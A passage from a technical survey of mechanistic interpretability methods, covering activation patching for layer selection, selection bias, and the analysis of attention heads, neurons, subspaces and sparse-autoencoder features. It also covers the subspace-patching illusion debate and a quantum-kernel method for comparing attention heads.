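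Their filter was attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the patching effect of every edge at once. They set the cut-off very low to keep edges with weak individual scores. The second method, edge pruning, gives each remaining edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The goal is to remove a required share of the edges while keeping the output close to the full model's. They also used the filter's scores as the starting mask values.

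Gu and colleagues compared the combined method with each part on its own. All three methods removed about 94% of the edges. The team measured accuracy against the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning alone | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Combined | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

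The combined method took 46% less time than pruning alone and lost 0.013 in accuracy. It was still almost 400 times slower than the filter alone, so it is only worth using if the extra 0.061 in accuracy over the filter matters.

The strict filter lost parts of the circuit, including some of the S-inhibition heads, which stop the name-copying heads from attending to the repeated name. The combined method kept all four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). The accuracy scores do not show which parts the strict filter lost.

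Gu and colleagues attribute this to cooperation between heads. Heads that share a job can each have a low individual score, so a strict cut can remove the whole group, even though losing all of them would damage the behaviour. A loose cut keeps these heads in, so edge pruning can evaluate them together with the rest of the circuit.

The choice of corrupted prompt probably matters too, since three of these four heads passed Zhang and Nanda's threshold when the corrupted prompt changed which name was repeated.

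For layer selection, this is a reason to include too many layers rather than too few, since an unnecessary layer only takes the researcher some extra time. But Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one small model and did not tune the filter's cut-off, so their results do not show how loose the filter should be in other settings.

A researcher can also use the scores without excluding any components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a related method in which the scores from a fast search set the starting point for a slower one. If the researcher uses the scores only in this way, the slower search can still recover a component that began with a low score.

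### Why the selected layer looks better than it is

If researchers use the same prompts to select a layer and to measure how strongly it affects the behaviour, the effect they report will tend to be too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) describes it as a well-documented problem in fields from economics to biomedical research.

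The error here comes from the choice of prompts, since patching the same prompt twice normally gives the same result. A layer's average score on 100 prompts will differ somewhat from its average over all the prompts the researcher could have used, and the layer with the highest score in a sweep is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high by chance.

Consider a made-up model in which all 12 layers have a true average score of 0.20. Sampling prompts adds an independent, normally distributed error to each layer's measured score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 12 such errors is, on average, about 1.63 standard deviations above zero. The expected score of the selected layer is therefore

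$$0.20 + 1.63 \times 0.05 \approx 0.28$$

The researcher would report an effect about 40% too large for a layer no more important than the others. On new prompts, that layer's expected score would fall to 0.20. The inflation would usually be smaller in a real sweep, because the layers are tested on the same prompts and so their errors tend to be correlated.

Using more prompts reduces the problem, and so does a large gap between the best layer and the rest. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a statistical study of randomised experiments, found the largest bias when samples were small, measurements were noisy and the leading options were nearly tied. When one option was clearly ahead, the bias was small and usually didn't need correcting. Bias is therefore less of a concern when the layer profile has one isolated peak than when the researcher picks the highest point on a broad plateau.

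### The warning from neuroscience

Brain researchers ran into the same problem when they chose a region using scans and then studied it using the same scans. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in their 2009 paper *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind. The distortion might be small or affect only a minor result, so they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

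The problem can also be severe. In one test, the team used all of their brain scans to select small volumes whose activity differed between experimental conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training set and a test set. A simple classifier appeared to identify from the activity which task a person was doing, and which category of object they were looking at, with over 90% accuracy. The team then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results.

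Selecting the volumes using independent data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category remained significant at about 75%. Circular selection had therefore created the task result and exaggerated the category result. Splitting the data after selection had not prevented this, because the test scans had already influenced which volumes were chosen.

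Selection can distort the results even when it finds the right place. Researchers simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for stronger activity in A than in D. When they reused the same data to compare A with B, they wrongly found a stronger response to A in 20 of 100 simulations, although only about five false positives were expected at the significance level they used.

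Using the same patching scores to select a layer and to test a claim about it can bias the test. Suppose a researcher selects a layer because patching it has a large effect on prompts about capital cities, then uses those scores to argue that the layer matters more for capitals than for languages. Even if the layer contributes to both, the comparison favours capitals, because sampling error that raised the layer's score on capitals also made it more likely to be selected.

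### How much scores vary between prompts

The size of the selection bias depends on how much patching scores vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for individual edges in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean with exact patching and often larger than the mean with attribution patching, so the faster method added considerable noise.

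If layer scores varied as much as the exact edge scores, 25 prompts would not be enough to rank the top layers in the invented profile reliably. Layer 5 would have a standard error of about $0.5 \times 0.27 / \sqrt{25} = 0.027$, and layer 6 about 0.031. If their errors were independent, the difference of 0.04 between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.041. Even if layer 6 really were better by 0.04, a new sample of 25 prompts would rank layer 5 above it roughly one time in six. Layer scores could well be more stable than edge scores because each layer combines many edges, so researchers should measure the variation in their own sweep.

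An edge's score can even change sign between samples of prompts, so that the edge appears to help the model in one sample and hinder it in another. Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on ten samples of prompts. On the "Mary and John" task, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small scored positive in some samples and negative in others. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen-2.5, a small Alibaba model, on multiple-choice questions.

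The team turned this variation into a selection rule using bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the original prompts with replacement. They kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely beyond a threshold. The interval was

$$\mu_e \pm z \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores across $\tau$ bootstrap samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\tau = 10$, this interval is probably too narrow to capture the uncertainty from sampling prompts. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide as usual.

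On the validation data, the filter still improved the circuit's performance on the task in all six combinations of model and task. When the goal was instead to match the full model's behaviour, including the parts that work against the correct answer, the filter helped in only two of the six.

Méloux and colleagues point out that selection can magnify small changes in scores. A component just above the cut-off in one sample may fall below it in the next, so repeated searches can return different circuits. They recommend repeating the analysis on at least 100 bootstrap samples. In a layer sweep, the researcher could report how often each layer is selected. A layer chosen in 98 of 100 samples is a much safer basis for detailed analysis than one chosen in 55.

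### Using separate prompts

The usual remedy for selection bias is to divide the prompts before running the sweep, using one set to choose the layers and another to measure their effects. If the fine stage also involves choices, such as which heads to include or which direction to use, the final test needs a third set that was not used to make any of the choices. Gu and colleagues, for example, used 200 examples for training, another 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing.

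Splitting the prompts in half leaves fewer for each step, which makes the selection less reliable. The researcher can recover some of this loss with cross-fitting, which means selecting layers on the first half and measuring them on the second, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. *Valuing Winners* found that both simple splitting and cross-fitting brought the bias close to zero. If the two halves select different layers, the average describes the selection procedure rather than any particular layer, and the researcher should report the disagreement.

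If every prompt follows the same template and only the names change, a random split produces two sets that share that template's peculiarities. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different templates for the same task can activate different circuits. Holding out whole templates is therefore a harder test of whether the selected layers matter for the task in general.

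Minder and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence. They defined the pairs for their layer search on the test split of their main dataset, so the prompts they used to choose layer 16 may overlap with those that produced the 83% result. The direction they found at layer 16 also worked on two other datasets, one requiring an extra step of reasoning and one of arithmetic problems. Those results are more convincing evidence that the choice of layer was not specific to the original prompts.

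## The second stage: heads, neurons, subspaces and features

After choosing a layer, the researcher has to decide what to look for inside it. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, 3,072 MLP neurons and an unlimited number of directions, since any weighted combination of neurons is a direction that later layers might use. Finer units can bring the analysis closer to what the model represents, but they also make it easier to find something that changes the output when patched yet plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

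### Attention heads

Head analysis usually starts with the same prompt pairs as the layer sweep, but the researcher patches one head's output at a time and computes a recovery score for each. *From Correlation to Cause* did this at the final token of the "Mary and John" prompts in GPT-2 small. Patching head 9.9 alone recovered 1.02 of the gap, 9.6 recovered 0.32 and 10.0 recovered 0.11, while 10.7 scored −0.54. Wang and colleagues had already identified all four as heads that act directly on the output. Finding them again took about seven minutes of CPU time.

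Wang and colleagues used path patching to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads, which a recovery score does not distinguish. They ran the original prompt, replaced one head's activation with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach a chosen target only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks, not through other heads. The target can be the logits or the input to a later head, so the method can also show which heads influence later heads.

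To find out what a head does with its input, the researcher turns to its weights. Two matrices summarise them. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head looks, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes after looking there. Leaving out normalisation, the score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$, and the head's output at $i$, are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

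The model turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1 over the positions available to position $i$. In GPT-2 small, a head's internal vectors have 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, so each head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

Wang and colleagues tested $W_{OV}$ for name copying. When they repeated the test with the sign of the matrix reversed, the two heads that work against the correct answer passed 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

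The team next asked how the heads that copy names find the right one. A head can receive information through its queries, keys or values. The values seemed to carry only the names to copy. The keys at "Mary" probably held little about the task, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the model has any sign that "John" will repeat. The team therefore applied path patching to the remaining input, the queries at the final token, and found four more heads in layers 7 and 8. They found the rest of the circuit by repeating the process.

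The table describes the resulting groups for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Head group | Active at | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | Copies information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Looks back at the first "John" and signals a repeated name |
| Induction | Second "John" | Produces a similar signal by looking at "went" |
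| S-inhibition | Final token | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final token | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Final token | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Final token | Copies the name if a researcher disables the name movers |

The 26 heads in these groups account for 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Together they find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of more than 100,000 examples.

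Attention patterns can mislead an analyst who already knows what a head usually does. Induction heads normally help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, but in this circuit the model uses their output to detect that "John" has appeared twice. The circuit also leaves out most of what the MLP blocks do. Disabling any one MLP block after the first had little effect, but disabling all of them together made the model unable to perform the task. An analyst who looks only at heads could therefore describe the routing in detail but miss other computation that the task needs.

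### Neurons

Neuron analysis takes the activations of an MLP block over many prompts. The block's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$h_{\text{ffn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{3072} a_k w_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on the current token and $w_k$ is its fixed output vector; the bias term is omitted. The researcher can patch one activation and measure the change in the answer, or multiply $w_k$ by the model's output weights to see which tokens the neuron promotes. The researcher then lists the inputs that activate the neuron and looks for a rule that describes them.

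In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used causal analysis to find the parts of several language models that mattered for short arithmetic problems, then examined the important neurons there. Many responded to a simple numerical pattern and promoted answers that fitted it. For example, one neuron might respond when an operand lies in a certain range, and another when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. The team sorted the neurons by type of pattern and concluded that the types together explained most of the models' accuracy. They called this a "bag of heuristics" because the correct answer is the one that many partial rules support, and no single neuron carries out addition.

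Later studies found more organisation than the name "bag of heuristics" suggests. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a linear component with several periodic ones, and add by manipulating that representation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described two parallel paths in a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer and the other worked out the last digit. These accounts can be compatible with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to a signal with a period of 10 would activate for 8, 18 and 28. An analyst sorting neurons one at a time would correctly file it under a rule about last digits, but would miss the shared representation that the signal comes from.

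The sorting step also depends on the patterns the researcher thinks to test. A neuron that fits none of them may do something unexpected or respond to several unrelated things. A good description of when a neuron activates also does not show that the neuron affects the model's predictions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on predictions that used it.

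### Subspaces

If a model stores a variable across many neurons, patching them one at a time may show only weak effects. The researcher can instead patch a subspace, which is a set of directions in the activation vector. In the simplest case, there is one direction $v$ of length 1. Let $h_A$ be the activation on the prompt that supplies the value and $h_B$ the activation on the prompt that receives it. The patched activation is

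$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\top} h_A - v^{\top} h_B)\, v$$

The bracket is the difference between the two activations along $v$. The patch adds that difference to $h_B$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. For a subspace with several directions, the researcher replaces the single projection with a projection matrix $P$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (I - P)\, h_B + P\, h_A$$

The harder part is choosing the directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from the effects of the patches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in a general form:

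1. Write down a simple causal model of the task with named variables, such as "which of the two names comes first".
2. Use it to work out what the answer should be if one variable took its value from another prompt and everything else stayed the same.
3. Apply a change of coordinates to the network's activations and assign a few of the new coordinates to that variable.
4. Patch those coordinates between prompts, and adjust the change of coordinates by gradient descent so that the network gives the answer from step 2. The network's own weights stay fixed.
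5. Repeat the patches on new prompts and record how often the network gives the expected answer. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS outputs a subspace and an accuracy. It optimises directly for an effect on the answer, so it is good at finding directions that control the model, but the model may not use those directions when it runs without a patch.

### Spectral directions in a tabular model

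Researchers can also choose directions without training on the effects of patches. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) combines whole-layer patching with this kind of subspace analysis. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets. Given the known points of a new dataset, it predicts missing values without further training. The team wanted to know whether these networks represent the frequency of a signal and use it to make predictions.

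They gave a six-layer network called DVA-PFN points from two sine waves with different frequencies, A and B. They replaced its internal state at the points to predict for A with the corresponding state for B, then measured the causal effect:

$$CE = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(\hat{y}_{\text{patched}}, \hat{y}_B)}{\text{MSE}(\hat{y}_A, \hat{y}_B)}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions. A causal effect of 0 means the patched predictions are as far from B's as A's were, and an effect of 1 means they match B's.

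Across 50 pairs of waves, patching the state entering the first layer had no effect, because that state contained only the prediction times, which were the same for both waves. Patching the state entering any later layer gave an effect of 0.999. This flat profile is more informative than it would be for a language model with every position patched, because later layers of this network still had access to the known points from A, yet they hardly changed the prediction back. One layer was apparently enough to bring in nearly all the information about the signal. But the sweep gave no reason to prefer layer 3 over layer 5, so the useful next step was to look within the state.

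The team ran 2,500 sine waves through each of three networks and computed the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then ranked the components by their correlation with frequency and patched the top few. In TabPFN 2.5, a widely used model with 192 dimensions at this point, patching a handful of these components moved predictions towards the other signal. Random directions made a meaningful difference only when the team patched more than 100 of them.

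A small network trained only on data from decision trees, with no waves or other smooth functions, gave a similar result. Of its 192 directions, the 16 most correlated with frequency had an average effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 with the weakest correlation.

This is good evidence that a small subspace carries most of the signal, but the comparison with random directions is weaker evidence that the subspace is specific to frequency. On average, $k$ random directions capture $k/192$ of the squared distance between two activations, so 16 capture about 8% and 96 capture half. Random directions would therefore do poorly whenever the difference between two activations lies mostly in a few directions, whatever those directions represent. Since the sine waves varied only in frequency and phase, directions with high variance were also likely to correlate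 with frequency. A stronger control would use directions with equally high variance but little correlation with frequency.

The real data had no known frequency, so Sharma and colleagues ordered the directions by variance alone. They patched between eight pairs of datasets with 5 to 499 columns. Halfway through TabPFN, the top 64 directions transferred 85–95% of the achievable effect in seven pairs and 59% in the eighth. Sixty-four random directions transferred 6–35%. These experiments found directions through which the known data affects predictions, but did not identify what those directions represent.

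### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a direction can change the answer in the expected way even when that direction plays no part in the model's usual computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the patched direction combines two others. The first varies between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second, which they call dormant, could affect later layers but stays constant across the prompts.

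A two-dimensional example shows how they combine. Suppose later layers ignore the horizontal axis and read the vertical one. The clean prompt has activation (1, 0) and the corrupted prompt has (−1, 0), so the two differ only on the axis that later layers ignore. Patching either axis alone changes nothing in the output. Now take the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations project onto it at $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, and the patch gives

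$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch has changed the vertical coordinate from 0 to 1, although it was 0 on both prompts. The horizontal difference between the prompts determined the size of the patch, and because the patch was applied along a diagonal, it changed the vertical coordinate too. If a vertical value of 1 happens to produce the clean answer, the patch looks successful.

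MLP blocks have many activation dimensions that don't affect the block's output. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps each block's 3,072 neuron activations to a vector of only 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 such dimensions. Some of them will usually vary with whatever the researcher is studying.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the "Mary and John" task. They patched between sentences that listed the two names in opposite orders, which reverses the signal that the S-inhibition heads send about where the repeated name is. They used DAS to find two directions to patch. One was in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter. The other was in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal to the name movers. They then removed the causally disconnected part of the MLP direction and patched again. No part of the residual stream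 is truly disconnected, so for the second direction they removed the part that does not affect the queries of the three name movers.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
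| Stream direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name after the patch, which was the patch's aim. The MLP direction removed nearly half the logit difference, but most of its effect depended on a component that cannot itself change the block's output. The stream direction kept most of its effect. Patching all the neurons together slightly strengthened the correct answer.

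The result held on prompts with new names and sentence templates, so overfitting is not an obvious explanation. When the team replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect similar directions to exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

The coarse stage can help here. If patching a whole component does almost nothing, a large effect from one direction inside it is suspicious, because the whole-component patch inserts values that the model actually produced together. A score for layer 8 as a whole would not have been enough, because the layer's attention heads do carry the signal. The researcher needs a separate score for the MLP block before trusting a direction inside it.

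The same problem affects evidence from editing facts. Meng and colleagues supported their claim about where the model recalls facts by editing the weights of a single MLP block. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction in the block's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the intervention lost almost all of its effect on the edited fact. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer where the model did not store the fact.

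### The dispute over the illusion

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that describes this variation well may also contain a disconnected part. A smaller effect after removing that part would then be weak evidence that the direction is not genuine.

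Wu and colleagues' example is a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals $x$. Everyone agrees that the third value carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, the output reached only 1.8. The legitimate direction had lost 80% of its effect, so it would count as illusory.

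That figure depends on how the researcher handles the vector's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the projection formula requires, brings the output back to 5. However, the test cannot separate the illusory direction from the legitimate one in this network, with or without rescaling. The network has only one output, so it responds to only one direction. With rescaling, both directions therefore become the same vector after the disconnected part is removed, and both give 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the legitimate one keeps.

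Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the directions. In a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP block with the residual stream that bypasses it. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the GPT-2 results.

Wu and colleagues also dispute those results. They regard a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failed search, because the model itself gets over 90% right and their own work with DAS often reaches much higher accuracies. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half the logit difference can matter even if it doesn't switch the answer by itself. Both points are reasonable, and both suggest that the direction in this MLP block is poor evidence for where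 the model normally represents name order. The criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction didn't need to represent anything general.

Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as an author of the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues.

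Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found the name-order signal in the same place. Patching one direction in the residual stream switched about 11% of answers before layer 8 and 69% after it, and that layer's attention output accounted for much of the increase. When they applied DAS to each of the layer's heads separately, accuracy was 0% for every head. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 lowered accuracy most, as Wang and colleagues' circuit would suggest, but those two together reached less than 20%, and full accuracy required all 12 heads.

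Each head could still carry some of the signal, because a head that supplied a fifth of it might never switch an answer alone and would still score 0%. But the result means that the two S-inhibition heads account for only part of what layer 8 contributes.

### Activations the model would not normally produce

The patched point (0, 1) in the two-dimensional example lies away from both natural activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Grant and colleagues argue that patching often produces activations that diverge from natural ones in this way. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching enough combinations of coordinates will produce points outside the natural distribution unless that distribution is a box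 aligned with the coordinates.

They also measured divergence in three existing methods. One patched along the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaced an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third used a variant of DAS. In all three, the intervened activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

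Whether this divergence matters depends on the claim. If later layers ignore the dimensions in which a patched activation is unusual, the model's output is the same as it would have been without the divergence. The divergence is a problem if the unusual values activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. That pathway can produce the expected answer and so appear to confirm the hypothesis, or it can cause changes that the researcher's prompts do not reveal.

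To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training for patched activations that move away from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. A version that targeted only the relevant directions also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present the method as an initial step. Low divergence would make one alternative explanation less likely, but it would still not show that the model uses the direction.

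### Features from sparse autoencoders

DAS needs a hypothesis about which variable to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to break activations into recurring features before anyone gives those features a meaning. It is a small network that reconstructs an activation $h$ from a longer list of feature values $f$, most of which are zero on any one input:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

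ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second discourages large or numerous active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature to guess what it represents, then removes its contribution from $h$ to see whether the model's output changes.

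*From Correlation to Cause* (May 2026), a preprint by Caleb Munigety, used such features in a five-stage procedure: designing hypotheses, extracting features, validating them causally, testing their robustness and integrating them into deployment. In practice, patching came before feature extraction because it determined where to train the autoencoder.

That place was the residual stream at the final token in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The autoencoder had 1,024 features and was trained on 2,000 "Mary and John" prompts. It reconstructed 99.8% of the variance with an average of 87 active features. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was much more active when that name was the correct answer than when it was the repeated name.

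Each of the ten most selective features corresponded to a different name. Removing one lowered the logit difference from about 3.8 by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the correct answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The features' causal effects were therefore specific to their names, but modest.

Removing 15 features together reduced the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the correct name still had the higher logit on 98.4% of prompts. The preprint concludes that the network has redundant ways to perform the task. The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. If a feature matters only for its own name, removing features for "Tom" and "Jane" should have little effect on a prompt whose answer is "Mary". Most prompts probably lost only one relevant feature. A better test would remove every feature that supports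 the same name.

The preprint also reports that more selective features tended to have smaller causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, the p-value is about 0.09, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. The individual values are also unstable. Removing the feature for "Sid" lowers the logit difference by 0.34 in one experiment and by 0.85 in the baseline for another. A safer conclusion is that high selectivity did not guarantee a large effect.

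To test robustness, Munigety rewrote the prompts in the form "it was John who handed a drink to". Head 9.9 still recovered 0.96 of the gap, close to its original score, and the features still activated strongly for their names. But the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42. In both wordings, the features perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts without that name. A feature can thus remain a reliable sign of the model's answer even when its influence on that answer has weakened.

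Munigety also tested eight names that were absent from the autoencoder's training prompts. None of the ten selected features was the most active for any of these names. The most active feature was always one of three others, including one that responded to "Anna", "Mark", "Tim" and "Kate". The autoencoder had learned features that applied beyond the training names, but the selection missed them because it ranked features by their selectivity for the training names.

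## One pipeline from start to finish: causal tracing and a quantum kernel

Pan's Quantum Sieve Tracer (February 2026) applies the two-stage design to factual recall in two small language models. It first selects a layer by ordinary causal tracing, then compares attention heads with a quantum kernel, a similarity measure that uses each head's activations as settings for preparing a quantum state. Pan concluded that the selected layer retrieves facts in one model and suppresses interference in the other. The calculations are simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it easier to see where the evidence for that contrast is weak.

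### From whole layers to five numbers per head

The models were Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with 16 layers of 32 heads, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 28 layers of 12 heads. For each one, Pan took these steps:

1. Run causal tracing and compute a recovery score for every layer.
2. Select one layer, which was layer 9 in Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. This cut the number of heads to examine from 512 to 32 in Llama and from 336 to 12 in Qwen.
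3. Run matched pairs of prompts and record the activations of each head in that layer.
4. Use logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs, to pick the five activation values per head that best separate the prompts.
5. Scale the five values and use each one as the rotation angle of a separate qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer.
6. Compute the fidelity, or overlap, between the quantum states of every pair of heads. The result is a matrix with one row and one column per head.
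7. Remove the heads identified by the analysis and measure the change in the correct token's probability.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced the same Llama model and the base version of the same Qwen model, and their results pointed to different places. They used 100 facts that each model predicted correctly and applied Meng and colleagues' noise method to attention and MLP outputs at the subject's last token. The strongest effects in Llama were in early MLP blocks, while the attention effect in Qwen was concentrated in the fourth layer.

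This suggests that layers 9 and 7 are not the only reasonable candidates. It does not show that Pan chose the wrong layers, because a layer profile depends on the site, the token position and the type of corruption. When Choe and colleagues held the most influential MLP layers in Llama at their corrupted values, the restored effect fell by 89%, compared with 11% for the most influential attention layers. They suspected that this test understates attention, since information can take other routes between tokens. Even so, a fine stage that analyses only attention heads may leave out much of what this Llama model does when it recalls a fact.

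### Deriving the kernel

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns the inner product of their feature vectors, often without computing those vectors. The tutorial *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) defines a quantum kernel as the squared overlap between the quantum states that encode the two points. For Pan's encoding, the kernel has a short formula.

The state of one qubit is a vector of length 1 with two components, written $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. The gate $R_y(\theta)$ rotates that vector. If the qubit starts at $|0\rangle$ and the $i$-th value of head A is $v_i$, the rotation gives

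$$R_y(v_i)\,|0\rangle = \cos\frac{v_i}{2}\,|0\rangle + \sin\frac{v_i}{2}\,|1\rangle$$

Let $w_i$ be the corresponding value for head B. The inner product of the two states is

$$\cos\frac{v_i}{2}\cos\frac{w_i}{2} + \sin\frac{v_i}{2}\sin\frac{w_i}{2} = \cos\frac{v_i - w_i}{2}$$

No gate connects one qubit to another, so the circuit creates no entanglement, and the inner product of two five-qubit states is the product of the five separate ones. Squaring it gives the fidelity:

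$$F(v, w) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \cos^2\frac{v_i - w_i}{2}$$

Schuld (2021), in *Supervised quantum machine learning models are kernel methods*, works through the same calculation for a single qubit. Thomos and Andronikos (2026), in *Where Does a Variational Quantum Classifier Lose Accuracy?*, give the full product and point out that it approaches a Gaussian kernel, a standard tool of classical machine learning, when the angles are small. For Pan's version the Gaussian is $\exp(-\sum_i (v_i - w_i)^2/4)$. The two are close until the heads become quite dissimilar:

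| Difference in each of the five values | Fidelity | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

On Pan's scaled range two values can differ by at most 2, so the smallest possible fidelity is about 0.002.

### What the quantum computer would add

Pan simulated the circuit, and an ordinary computer can calculate the same kernel value for a pair of heads from five cosines. Comparing all 32 Llama heads with one another requires 2,480 cosines, five for each of the 496 pairs. Quantum hardware would return the same kernel with added measurement noise.

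The large space of quantum states does not change this. The number of components in a state doubles with each added qubit, but a five-qubit state has only 32, fewer than the 64 values in one of these Llama heads. Even if Pan had added gates that entangle the qubits, a laptop could easily have stored and updated the 32 numbers. Schuld argues that a quantum model of this type differs from a classical one only if its kernel is hard for a classical computer to evaluate.

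Entanglement might still have produced a more useful kernel, but the evidence from small classification problems is discouraging. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, tested 12 quantum models on 160 datasets and found that standard classical models did better overall. The quantum models were often at least as accurate with entanglement removed.

The kernel can still be useful as a classical method. Each factor in the product expands to

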